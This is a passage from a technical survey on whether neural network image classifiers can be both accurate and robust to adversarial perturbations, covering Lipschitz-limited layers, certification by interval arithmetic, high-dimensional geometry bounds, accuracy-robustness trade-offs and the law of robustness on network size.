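*T* rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each further application doubles the number of teeth, so after *k* applications the graph has 2^*k* pieces, with slopes of 2^*k* and −2^*k* in turn. *S* is 0 up to 1/4, rises with slope 2, and is 1 from 3/4 onwards. It leaves 1/2 where it is and doubles every other input's distance from 1/2 until the output reaches 0 or 1. Applying it *k* times gives

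$$S^k(x) = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 + 2^k\left(x-\tfrac12\right)\right)\right),$$

which is constant except in a band of width 2^(−*k*) around 1/2. Both networks have the Lipschitz constant 2^*k*. Let each network answer "positive" when its output is at least 1/2. For *k* = 10, they compare as follows.

| | *T* applied 10 times | *S* applied 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 61 | 61 |
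| Lipschitz constant | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Share of the interval where the function is steep | 100% | about 0.1% |
| Places where the label switches | 1,024 | 1 |
| Inputs that keep their label under any change up to 0.001 | none | 99.8% |
| Inputs that keep their label under any change up to 0.1 | none | 80% |

The two networks can also fit the same data perfectly. If the data are a negative example at 0.25 and a positive one at 769/1,024 (about 0.751), both networks output exactly 0 at the first point and exactly 1 at the second. But a shift of just over 1/2,048 (about 0.0005) can change the first network's answer at either point, while no shift smaller than 0.25 changes the second network's answer.

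Both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1,024. Each output is 1/2 away from the threshold, so this constant guarantees that the label stays the same for input shifts smaller than 1/2,048. The first network's label does change at a shift of 1/2,048, but the second network keeps its label for shifts up to about 500 times larger.

In this example, the first function is the fragile one, and it is also the one that benefits from depth. A single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce its 1,024 pieces, while two units with large weights are enough for the second function. This does not carry over directly to images, where a robust function may be complicated and extra layers may let a network represent it with far fewer units. But the example shows that depth lets a network represent more complex functions, while the weights determine where those functions change.

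### Layers that may not expand distances

A limit on the Lipschitz constant would exclude both the robust network and the fragile one. Nothing would be lost here, because the score *x* − 1/2 also switches at 1/2 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) examines what is lost under such a limit in general.

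Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant is attractive because a small constant guarantees robustness at any input where the class scores are far enough apart. The limit is also easy to impose layer by layer. The network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if no layer expands distances, the network doesn't either.

Cohen and colleagues asked whether networks of this kind can still approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. ReLU networks cannot, as earlier work by Huster had shown, and they fail even on the absolute value |*x*|. For the max norm, this is because a layer that may not expand distances can have absolute weights totalling at most 1 into each unit. For the output to have slope −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, every unit that feeds it must then also have slopes of size 1 with opposite signs on the two sides. A ReLU can't produce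 this from a straight line, because it either copies the slope or replaces it with zero. The units in the previous layer must therefore already have this bent shape, and so must those in every earlier layer, which is impossible because the network's input is a straight line.

Without the limit on each layer, a ReLU network can compute |*x*| as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), which has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. But the output weights total 2, so a network that obeys the limit must halve them and compute |*x*|/2. With its threshold halved too, this network gives the same labels, but its margin is half as large, and so is the perturbation it is guaranteed to withstand. ReLU networks can thus represent |*x*|, but not in a form whose layers certify its full robustness.

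Activations that sort their inputs avoid this loss. GroupSort divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. Given *x* and −*x*, it returns −|*x*| and |*x*|. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it does not discard part of the signal as ReLU does. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and Lucas that networks that sort in pairs can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 if they can be arbitrarily deep. Cohen and colleagues then prove that three layers are enough, in the max norm, if each activation sorts its whole layer. Their proof uses the fact that any continuous piecewise linear function can be built from minima and maxima of linear functions.

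In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, two-layer sorting networks failed to learn a simple roof-shaped function of two inputs that three-layer networks learned. A two-layer network sorts only once and then takes a fixed weighted sum. A third layer adds a second sort, which lets the network discard different values for different inputs. Cohen and colleagues did not prove that two layers are too few, and adding layers beyond the third brings no further advantage if width is unlimited.

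### Networks whose robustness arithmetic can certify

Another way to certify a network is interval arithmetic. It replaces each input value *x* with the interval from *x* − *ε* to *x* + *ε* and calculates the lowest and highest values each operation could output. If the final interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, no attack within the max-norm budget can change the label.

Interval arithmetic gives safe bounds, but they are often too wide because it treats quantities that depend on the same input as if they could vary independently. For the tent map on inputs from 0.4 to 0.6, it combines 2·[0.4, 0.6] with −4·[0, 0.1] and returns the interval from 0.4 to 1.2, although the true outputs range from 0.8 to 1. With a threshold of 1/2, it would fail to certify that the network is robust on these inputs, even though the label cannot change.

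Some network always avoids this problem. For any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region, and any *δ* > 0, there is a network for which interval arithmetic gives bounds within *δ* of the true minimum and maximum of *f* on every box of inputs. Baader and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks, and Wang and colleagues extended it to most activation functions in common use. If a continuous robust classifier exists for a task, then there is also a network that matches its labels, and interval arithmetic can certify that network's max-norm robustness.

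The proof builds the network by dividing the input space into a grid and adding up units that respond to particular boxes. The network's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, even two cells per colour value would give 2^3,072 cells, a number with 925 digits. Wang and colleagues also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can construct such networks in general, even starting from a network that is already robust.

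## Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists at all

The representation theorems start from a robust function and build a network that matches it. They are no evidence for premise 2, that a real task has such a function. In 2018, three research groups used high-dimensional geometry to argue that no classifier can be robust for some kinds of data. If the argument held for photographs, adding layers could not help, because the argument covers every rule that assigns labels to inputs.

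### Rare errors close to almost every point

The idea is older than those papers. According to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, David Choi suggested at a reading group that adversarial examples might be generic in very high dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface, so most inputs should be close to some decision boundary unless the margin between classes is very large.

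The argument is simplest on a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions. The squared coordinates of a point add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√*n* in size, or 0.045 for *n* = 500. Whichever direction is "up", nearly all points lie within a few times 0.045 of the equator. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere. Heights above the equator are nearly normally distributed, so the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is therefore only about 0.10 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

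An isoperimetric inequality extends this to errors of any shape. Among all regions that hold 1% of the sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point. Using this fact, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that a classifier with error rate *μ* has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

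$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For *n* = 500, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the bound by training classifiers to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere. The researchers also trained an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters and a network with one hidden layer of squaring units. In all three designs, the errors were about as far away as the bound allows for the measured error rate, so extra depth could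 hardly increase that distance without lowering the error rate.

Yet an accurate and robust classifier exists for this task. A rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors and withstands every perturbation smaller than 0.15. With unlimited training points, the squaring network learned a boundary with no errors on either sphere. The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so premise 2 is true here and the ReLU network's failure falls under premise 4.

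### A theorem about pictures

A threat to premise 2 itself comes from data with no gap between the classes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat a picture with *n* colour values as a point in the cube [0, 1]^*n*. They assume that the pictures of class *c* have a probability density that never exceeds some number *U*, where a density of 1 everywhere would mean that the class fills the cube evenly. The classifier may be any rule that gives the label *c* to a share *f* of the cube, with *f* at most 1/2. Then a random picture from class *c* is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance *ε* of a point with another label, with probability at least

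$$1 - U\left[1-\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-f)+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\right)\right].$$

For example, suppose ten classes divide the cube equally, so that *U* = 10 and *f* = 0.1. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the formula gives 94%. The formula does not depend on the number of colour values, *n*, although the cube's diagonal grows with √*n*. For CIFAR-10 the diagonal is 55.4, so a step of less than 1% of its length can change almost every label.

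The same formula holds for the max norm but is much weaker there, giving only 13% at 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a better proof could not strengthen the bound much, because some classifiers nearly reach it. One example is a two-class rule that checks only whether one colour value exceeds 1/2. If pictures fill the cube evenly, a max-norm change of 8/255 can flip the answer for 6.3% of them, which is what the formula gives for two equal classes. A Euclidean change of 0.5 can flip it for all of them.

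The theorem also counts any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example, even if the true class has changed. If the classes fill the cube and touch, even a perfect classifier must switch labels at their border. Small changes would then alter what the picture shows, and people would be "fooled" as easily as networks.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function *g* turns *d* random normal numbers into a picture. If *g* has Lipschitz constant *L* and no label covers more than half of the pictures, at least 83% of pictures have a differently labelled picture within a distance of 2*L*. If *g* is scaled so that pictures have the same average norm as the vectors of random numbers, that average is at least √(*d* − 1), so for large *d* and moderate *L* a change of 2*L* is small relative to a typical picture's norm.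 Under these assumptions, the result would also apply to the human visual system. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust, no smooth generator with a very large *d* can describe natural images.

They also calculated the limit for a generator with *d* = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. Whatever the classifier, a perturbation of 10% of the picture's length can change the label of at least a quarter of the generator's pictures. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture has a Euclidean length of 27.7, so 10% is about 2.8, more than five times the usual budget. By the same measure, an ordinarily trained ResNet failed at 0.02% and an adversarially trained one at 0.2%, both far below the geometric limit.

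### Photographs do not fill the cube

The cube theorem depends heavily on *U*. In the ten-class example, the guarantee disappears once *U* exceeds about 178. A class confined to one half of the range in just eight of its colour values has a *U* of at least 2^8 = 256. Photographs are much more constrained than that, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how many dimensions the pictures in a CIFAR-10 class vary along. Out of 3,072 dimensions, they found roughly 10 using a measure based on variance and roughly 20 using one based on distances between nearest neighbours. The second method can underestimate the dimension when samples are few, but the true figure would have to be far higher before the pictures came close to filling the cube of possible pixel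 values.

Shafahi and colleagues argued that high dimension alone does not make classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a *b* × *b* block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by *b*². They proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of *b*, as does the length of the image vector, so the enlarged task is no harder. Ordinary training still produced more vulnerable networks on the enlarged digits, and they attribute this to the training process.

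Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with images of digits measuring 56 by 56 pixels. The two tasks have about the same number of dimensions, but CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the highest achievable robustness is lower for more varied pictures. That may be true, but these results cannot establish it, because adversarial training may also fall further short of that maximum on harder tasks.

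Gilmer and colleagues tested whether geometry is the obstacle to robustness on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and is at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from them. A convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, about a fifth of what the geometry would have allowed. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, add that isoperimetry can't explain why a simple gradient step finds adversarial examples so easily.

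### Classes with a gap between them

Choi's exception, a very large margin, turned out to matter. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation of four image datasets in the max norm: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). For each picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, and its last column gives half the smallest such distance between training pictures.

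| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest budget the training pictures allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training examples, including copies of one picture with conflicting labels. The Restricted ImageNet figure includes a similar correction for three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures. No classifier can match both labels when identical pictures are labeled differently, but such cases are too rare to affect accuracy noticeably.

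Half the distance matters because two budgets must fit between the pictures without overlapping. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier then exists. For two classes, *A* and *B*, whose members are always at least 2*r* apart, they define the score

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, B) - \mathrm{dist}(x, A)}{2r},$$

where dist is the distance to the nearest member of a class, and a positive score means *A*. At any member of *A* the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2*r*, so the score is at least 1. Neither distance can change by more than the size of the perturbation, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/*r*, and no perturbation smaller than *r* can change the label. The score is also continuous, so a wide enough network can approximate it.

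This existence result is strong for the collected pictures but weaker for new ones. The score uses the distance to every possible member of a class, including photographs nobody has taken yet, so a program that knows only the training pictures can't calculate it. A new picture of a cat may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. Separation is also easy to achieve. Two different photographs usually differ a lot in at least one of thousands of colour values, so randomly assigned labels would probably pass a similar test once near-duplicates were removed. The measurements remove an objection to premise 2, but they don't show that the robust function is simple or easy to learn.

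### Human vision as an existence proof

People correctly name new photographs even after an attacker has altered them, so some physical system is both accurate and robust to those alterations. But *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, so human vision does not prove that robustness is compatible with the highest accuracy networks reach.

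People may also be less robust than they seem. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people altered pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, and changed colour values by up to 32 of 256 levels. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down, to check whether any effect came only from reduced picture quality. They report that the adversarial perturbations influenced people's choices. The researchers judged that people with unlimited time would still see the original class.

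These attacks on people were weak by the standards of the field, because the researchers could not calculate gradients through a brain and had to reuse perturbations that worked on networks. A direct attack might show that people are less robust than these attacks suggested.

When the perturbation budget is large enough to change what people see in an image, a classifier should not resist every perturbation within it. Elsayed and colleagues describe a cat picture that other researchers altered until a network labelled it a computer from many viewpoints. The altered picture has features that look computer-like to people. Tsipras and colleagues found that the features of adversarially trained networks allow smooth transitions from one class to another, similar to those that image generators produce.

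### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

Even where a robust classifier exists, it may have to give up some accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which this is unavoidable. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals *y* with probability 0.95 and −*y* otherwise. Each of *d* further features is a normal random number with mean *ηy* and variance 1, where *η* is small, so each is only weakly correlated with the label.

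With *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.03, each faint feature is almost useless alone, but the average of them all has mean 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.06 can shift every faint feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The average then has mean −0.03*y*, and its sign gives the right label only about 0.1% of the time. A rule that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

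Every classifier faces this conflict between accuracy and robustness. In 5% of cases the first feature is wrong and only the faint features reveal the label. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four fifths of these rare cases right, so it must follow the faint features there. But an attack on a normal case produces exactly the same kind of input, in which the first feature indicates one label and the faint features indicate the other. The classifier therefore mislabels at least four fifths of the attacked normal cases, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, a classifier with accuracy 1 − *δ* has robust accuracy of at most 19*δ*, regardless of how much data it is trained on or how many layers it has.

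Yang and colleagues reply that standard image datasets don't resemble this task. The task's two classes overlap because normal distributions extend without limit. The theorem also requires a budget of at least 2*η*, the full distance between the class averages in each faint feature, whereas the usual image budgets are less than half the smallest distance between pictures of different classes. The reply is convincing about the existence of an accurate and robust classifier, but it does not show that training can avoid the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that networks may rely on fragile features even if a perfect classifier exists.

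In practice the trade-off is large. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy on test pictures and 0% under a ten-step attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. On the training pictures, however, the adversarially trained network reached 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% under attack. It was thus both accurate and fairly robust on the pictures it had learned from, at least against a ten-step attack, but did worse on new ones. These results therefore don't point to a conflict between accuracy and robustness built into the data.

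### How large the budget can be

Premise 2 is false if the attacker's budget is large enough. With a max-norm budget of 1/2, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. At 8/255, the premise holds for the collected CIFAR-10 pictures, which are far enough apart to allow a budget of up to 27/255. For SVHN, the limit is about 12/255.

There is less direct evidence that an accurate classifier can be robust at the Euclidean budget of 0.5, because Yang and colleagues measured only max-norm distances. Euclidean distances are at least as large, but for CIFAR-10 that alone guarantees robustness only up to 0.106. However, two pictures with different labels would conflict at a budget of 0.5 only if they were within 1.0 of each other. The root-mean-square difference between their colour values would then be less than five levels, so they would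 look nearly identical, and clear photographs of different things, such as a cat and a truck, are not that close.

For photographs outside the datasets, no measurement of the separation between classes can settle whether an accurate and robust classifier exists. The evidence that one does comes mainly from human vision. This evidence is good at the standard perturbation budgets, but it weakens as the budget approaches the size at which people start to see something else, and that size varies from picture to picture.

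## How large a network must be to be robust

Premise 3 is that if a robust classifier for photographs exists, a network of practical size can represent it. The universal approximation theorem guarantees only that some width is enough. Later theorems give sizes, which depend heavily on whether the network must be robust only at its training points or also at new ones. Below, *n* is the number of training points and *d* is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, *n* = 50,000 and *d* = 3,072.

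### Robustness at the training points

A ReLU network needs few parameters just to fit its data. About √*n* are enough to fit any labels to any *n* distinct points, ignoring logarithmic factors and the roughly *d* weights attached to the input. For CIFAR-10, √*n* is about 224. The network does this by storing many labels in the digits of a single weight. Such networks are narrow and very deep, so depth does save parameters when the goal is only to fit the data.

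Robust memorization asks for more: the network must give the right label throughout a ball around each training point. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the cost grows with the size of the balls. They measure that size by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon}{\tfrac12 \times \text{separation}},$$

where *ε* is the Euclidean budget and the separation is the smallest distance between two points with different labels. At *ρ* = 1 the closest balls touch, and no continuous function can fit them all. Only the ratio matters, because rescaling the inputs changes the budget and the separation together, and the first layer's weights can absorb the change.

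| Ratio *ρ* | The same range for CIFAR-10 | Parameters that suffice, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5*n*√*d*) | up to 0.00000007 | √*n* |
| from there to 1/(5√*d*) | up to 0.0036 | *n* *d*^(1/4) *ρ*^(1/2) |
| from there to 1 | up to 1 | *n* *d*² *ρ*⁴ |

In the top row, a robust network needs no more parameters than one that only fits the data, but the radius of the balls is about 14 million times smaller than half the separation. The usual budget of 0.5 always falls in the bottom row. Half the separation is at most 27.7, half the diagonal of the cube of possible pictures, so *ρ* is at least 0.018. In that row, the number of parameters needed rises steeply with *ρ*. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives 47 million parameters at *ρ* = 0.1 and 3.8 billion at *ρ* = 0.3.

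The construction for very small balls first projects the data into a space with only about log *n* dimensions. It then lays a grid over this space, numbers the cells, and memorizes a label for each number. A ReLU network is continuous, so it misnumbers points in thin bands along the cell walls, and every ball must avoid these bands. Each ball rules out some grid positions, and a position that works for all *n* balls is guaranteed only if the balls are about *n* times smaller than the cells. The projection also shrinks the distances between points but not the balls, which is why the threshold includes √*d*.

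The guarantee in the middle row is weaker. Some balls there cross the bands, so Kim and colleagues guarantee only that a random point in each ball gets the right label with a probability as close to 1 as desired. An attacker could deliberately look for the bands. Units that jump from 0 to 1 would remove the error, and an older construction with about *n* parameters also avoids it.

Kim and colleagues also proved that, for some datasets, the first hidden layer needs at least *ρ*² min(*n* − 1, *d*) units, however many layers follow it. At *ρ* = 0.3 and CIFAR-10's dimensions, that is 277 units.

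The proof uses *d* points with the same label, each one unit along a different axis, and a point at the origin with the other label. If the first layer has *m* units, fewer than *d*, then there is a subspace of at least *d* − *m* dimensions along which moving the input doesn't change the layer's output. The squared distances from the *d* axis points to this subspace add up to at most *m*, so at least one axis point is within √(*m*/*d*) of it. If *ρ* is larger than √(*m*/*d*), some input in the ball around that axis point and some input in the ball around the origin produce the same first-layer output. The later layers then give both inputs the same label, so a robust network needs *m* to be at least *ρ*²*d*.

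For larger ratios, a wide gap remains between the number of parameters known to be necessary and the number known to be sufficient. But in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that about *nd* non-zero weights, times a logarithmic factor, are enough for robustness at the training points whenever the budget is less than a quarter of the separation. For CIFAR-10, *nd* is 154 million, which is large but practical. The result also holds in the max norm, where CIFAR-10's separation of 0.212 allows budgets up to 0.053, well above 8/255. We would expect a count of this order if the network used about *d* weights to measure the distance to each training picture.

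### Robustness at new points

Robustness on new points can require a far larger network. Li and colleagues constructed two classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly, but any network that classifies them robustly must be exponentially large in *d*.

The construction starts with a grid of points on a flat surface, with *K* positions along each of *d* − 1 directions. It then moves each point a tiny distance off the surface, up for a positive label and down for a negative one. An ordinary classifier only has to check whether a point is above the surface. A robust classifier must give the same label to the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each shifted point. The ball's radius is much larger than the shift, so the ball includes the original grid point, which must get that label too. The classifier's boundary therefore has to bulge down around every positive point and up around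 every negative one.

The shifts can follow any pattern, so there are 2^(*K*^(*d*−1)) possible sets of labels for the grid. Networks with a given number of parameters can produce only a limited number of these patterns, however the parameters are arranged in layers. Li and colleagues deduce that, for some pattern, a network needs at least on the order of *K*^((*d*−1)/6) parameters to bring its robust error below a fixed positive level. Unlimited training data would not help, because the limit applies to every function a smaller network can represent. With CIFAR-10's separation, *K* would be 4 and the grid would have 4^3,071 points, a number with 1,849 digits.

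Classifying photographs robustly is probably much easier than this worst case. The labels in the construction depend on an invisible shift in one coordinate and follow no pattern from one grid point to the next. People recognise altered photographs, and their brains have far fewer than exponentially many connections. Li and colleagues also proved that if separation is the only assumption, even ordinary accuracy on new points can require an exponentially large network. Image classifiers are accurate without being that large, so photographs must have helpful structure that the worst case lacks.

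Li and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that limited expressive power causes the large drop in robust accuracy between training and new pictures, whereas Yang and colleagues had blamed training methods. The theorem shows that a small robust network may not exist even when the classes are far apart or can be separated by a flat boundary, but it doesn't show that real photographs need a network larger than those in use.

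Pictures may also vary along far fewer than *d* dimensions. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a smooth *k*-dimensional surface, a network can be robust with a size exponential in roughly *k*, up to a factor of log *d* in the exponent. But this guarantee covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, and an attacker who changes pixels freely will usually move the picture off it.

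They also prove that exponential growth in *k* is unavoidable in the worst case, with a lower limit of order

$$\left(\text{separation} \times \sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10, with a separation of 0.212 and *k* = 20, the number in brackets is about 2.6. The negative exponent makes the result less than 1, so the limit does not rule out any network.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a network needs if its Lipschitz constant is to stay small. They assume that the labels are noisy, with an average variance *σ*² that no function of the input can predict. If a function *f* with *p* parameters fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is large:

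$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2 \le \sigma^2-\eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here *η* is how far the training error falls below the noise level, and the sign ≳ omits constant and logarithmic factors. A network with as many parameters as training points has a Lipschitz constant of order √*d*, and a Lipschitz constant of order 1 requires about *nd* parameters. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1.5 million parameters, √(*nd*/*p*) is about 10.

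The law also assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that limited classifiers on the sphere in the previous section. Isoperimetry means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant *L* takes nearly the same value at most inputs. For inputs of typical length 1, its values are usually within about *L*/√*d* of their average.

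The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, +1 or −1. Take a single function, fixed before anyone draws the data. Its values cluster around their average, so they can't often be near +1 and also often be near −1. At least one of these events has a probability of no more than about exp(−*d*/*L*²). Roughly half the points have each label, so the chance that the function fits all *n* of them is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A family with *p* parameters contains about *e*^*p* meaningfully different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

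$$\exp\left(p-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right),$$

which is negligible unless *L*² is at least about *nd*/*p*.

Bubeck and Sellke show that this limit is nearly the best possible by constructing a function that is a sum of smooth bumps, one at each training point, with a height equal to the point's label. Storing the positions and labels takes *n*(*d* + 1) numbers, and the function has a Lipschitz constant of order 1 if the points are far enough apart. It is robust at every training point, but it outputs zero far from all of them, so it does not generalize to new pictures.

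The law depends on the number of parameters and hardly at all on how many layers contain them. For a network with *D* layers, Bubeck and Sellke's general bound is √(*nd*/(*Dp*)). *D* almost disappears from this bound if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays within a polynomial limit, in which case the bound gives little reason to put parameters into extra layers. Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which depth gives a real advantage, and they leave its exact role open. A weight that a convolutional network reuses in many places counts as one parameter. Compressing a large network into a small one doesn't avoid the law unless the original was exponentially large.

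Bubeck and Sellke showed that some limit on the weights is necessary by building a three-layer network, with a very complicated activation function, in which one very large parameter selects a function from a long list. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer need no such limit, apart from one logarithmic factor. To be robust, these networks need roughly one hidden unit per training point, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to functions with several outputs, such as the ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and to training samples that depend on one another.

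The isoperimetry assumption matters much more. Without it, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) falls to order √(*n*/*p*). The factor *d* disappears, so *n* parameters, rather than *nd*, may be enough for a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

### How many parameters real data demand

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry in all their pixel dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds if *d* is replaced by the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary, and they point to curved surfaces for which this can be proved. For this number, the table uses the rough estimates that Bubeck and Sellke cite, 10 for MNIST and 40 for ImageNet, and the range of 10 to 20 that Salvatore and colleagues measured within CIFAR-10 classes.

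| Dataset | Images, *n* | Values per image, *d* | *nd* | Intrinsic dimension | *n* × intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million | about 10 | 0.6 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | 10 to 20 | 0.5 to 1 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 200,000 | 2.8 trillion | about 40 | 560 million |

The two counts differ by a factor of roughly 80 for MNIST and 5,000 for ImageNet, so the law gives no firm figure for real images. The lower counts may also be underestimates, because data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke allow for this by using an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives about 1 to 10 million parameters, not far from the sizes at which adversarially trained networks became robust in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

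In their best-known speculation, Bubeck and Sellke assume that ImageNet's effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of values per image, and conclude that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet by then had 100 million to 1 billion, so robust ImageNet models may have been lacking only because the networks were too small. But the estimate of 40 dimensions from the same paper gives 560 million parameters, well within that range. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, and it is too uncertain to show that size was the obstacle.

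### A global constant and a local attack

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a classifier is fragile, because the places where its scores change steeply may be far from most inputs, as they were in the network that applied the map *S* ten times. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would multiply the constant by 100 without changing any labels.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, meet much of this objection by replacing the constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. They consider a finite set of classifiers, with *p* now standing for the logarithm of their number. Under isoperimetry and with noisy labels, a classifier that fits the training data better than any classifier in the set can predict new data has an average distance of at most about

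$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

where *η* is again the margin by which it fits too well, and *p* is at least *n*. A second term of order 1/√*d* takes over when it is larger. A classifier with *p* close to *n* is therefore near a decision boundary at most inputs. If its average distance were 0.018, which is 1/√*d* for CIFAR-10, no more than 18% of inputs could be farther than 0.1 from a boundary.

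The restriction to a finite set is mild. A network whose weights take 32 bits each is one of 2^(32 × number of weights) possibilities, so the theorem covers any network stored this way, with *p* equal to about 22 times the number of weights. The version for infinite families again uses a Lipschitz constant, but it divides the score by that constant, so rescaling has no effect.

Both laws describe networks that fit noisy training labels, while robust accuracy is measured on new pictures. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared error. If a function has training error *E* and Lipschitz constant *L*, an attacker with budget *ε* can raise its training error to at most (√*E* + *Lε*)². On new data, the error can't fall below the noise level *σ*², with or without an attack. If *σ*² = 0.25, *E* = 0.04 and *Lε* = 0.1, the robust training error is at most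 0.09, but the robust test error is at least 0.25. A smooth function that has memorized noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than on new data.

This gap is real, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker can change a correct answer, because even the best possible function has an error of *σ*² on noisy labels. More and colleagues also point out that their bounds don't contain the number of parameters. Their work therefore doesn't show that a network with *nd* parameters will be robust on new pictures.

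### What size can and cannot explain

The law of robustness gives a necessary condition. Under its assumptions, a network that is too small must be steep somewhere, but a large network can be steep too. Its extra weights can be zero, so that it computes the same fragile function as a smaller network. Similarly, some added layers can pass their inputs on unchanged.

Even in simplified settings, having enough parameters does not guarantee that training will take advantage of them. Von Berg and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that enough parameters suffice for smooth regression under lazy training, in which the weights hardly move. The same researchers found that this is not true of a related model whose hidden weights are random and fixed.

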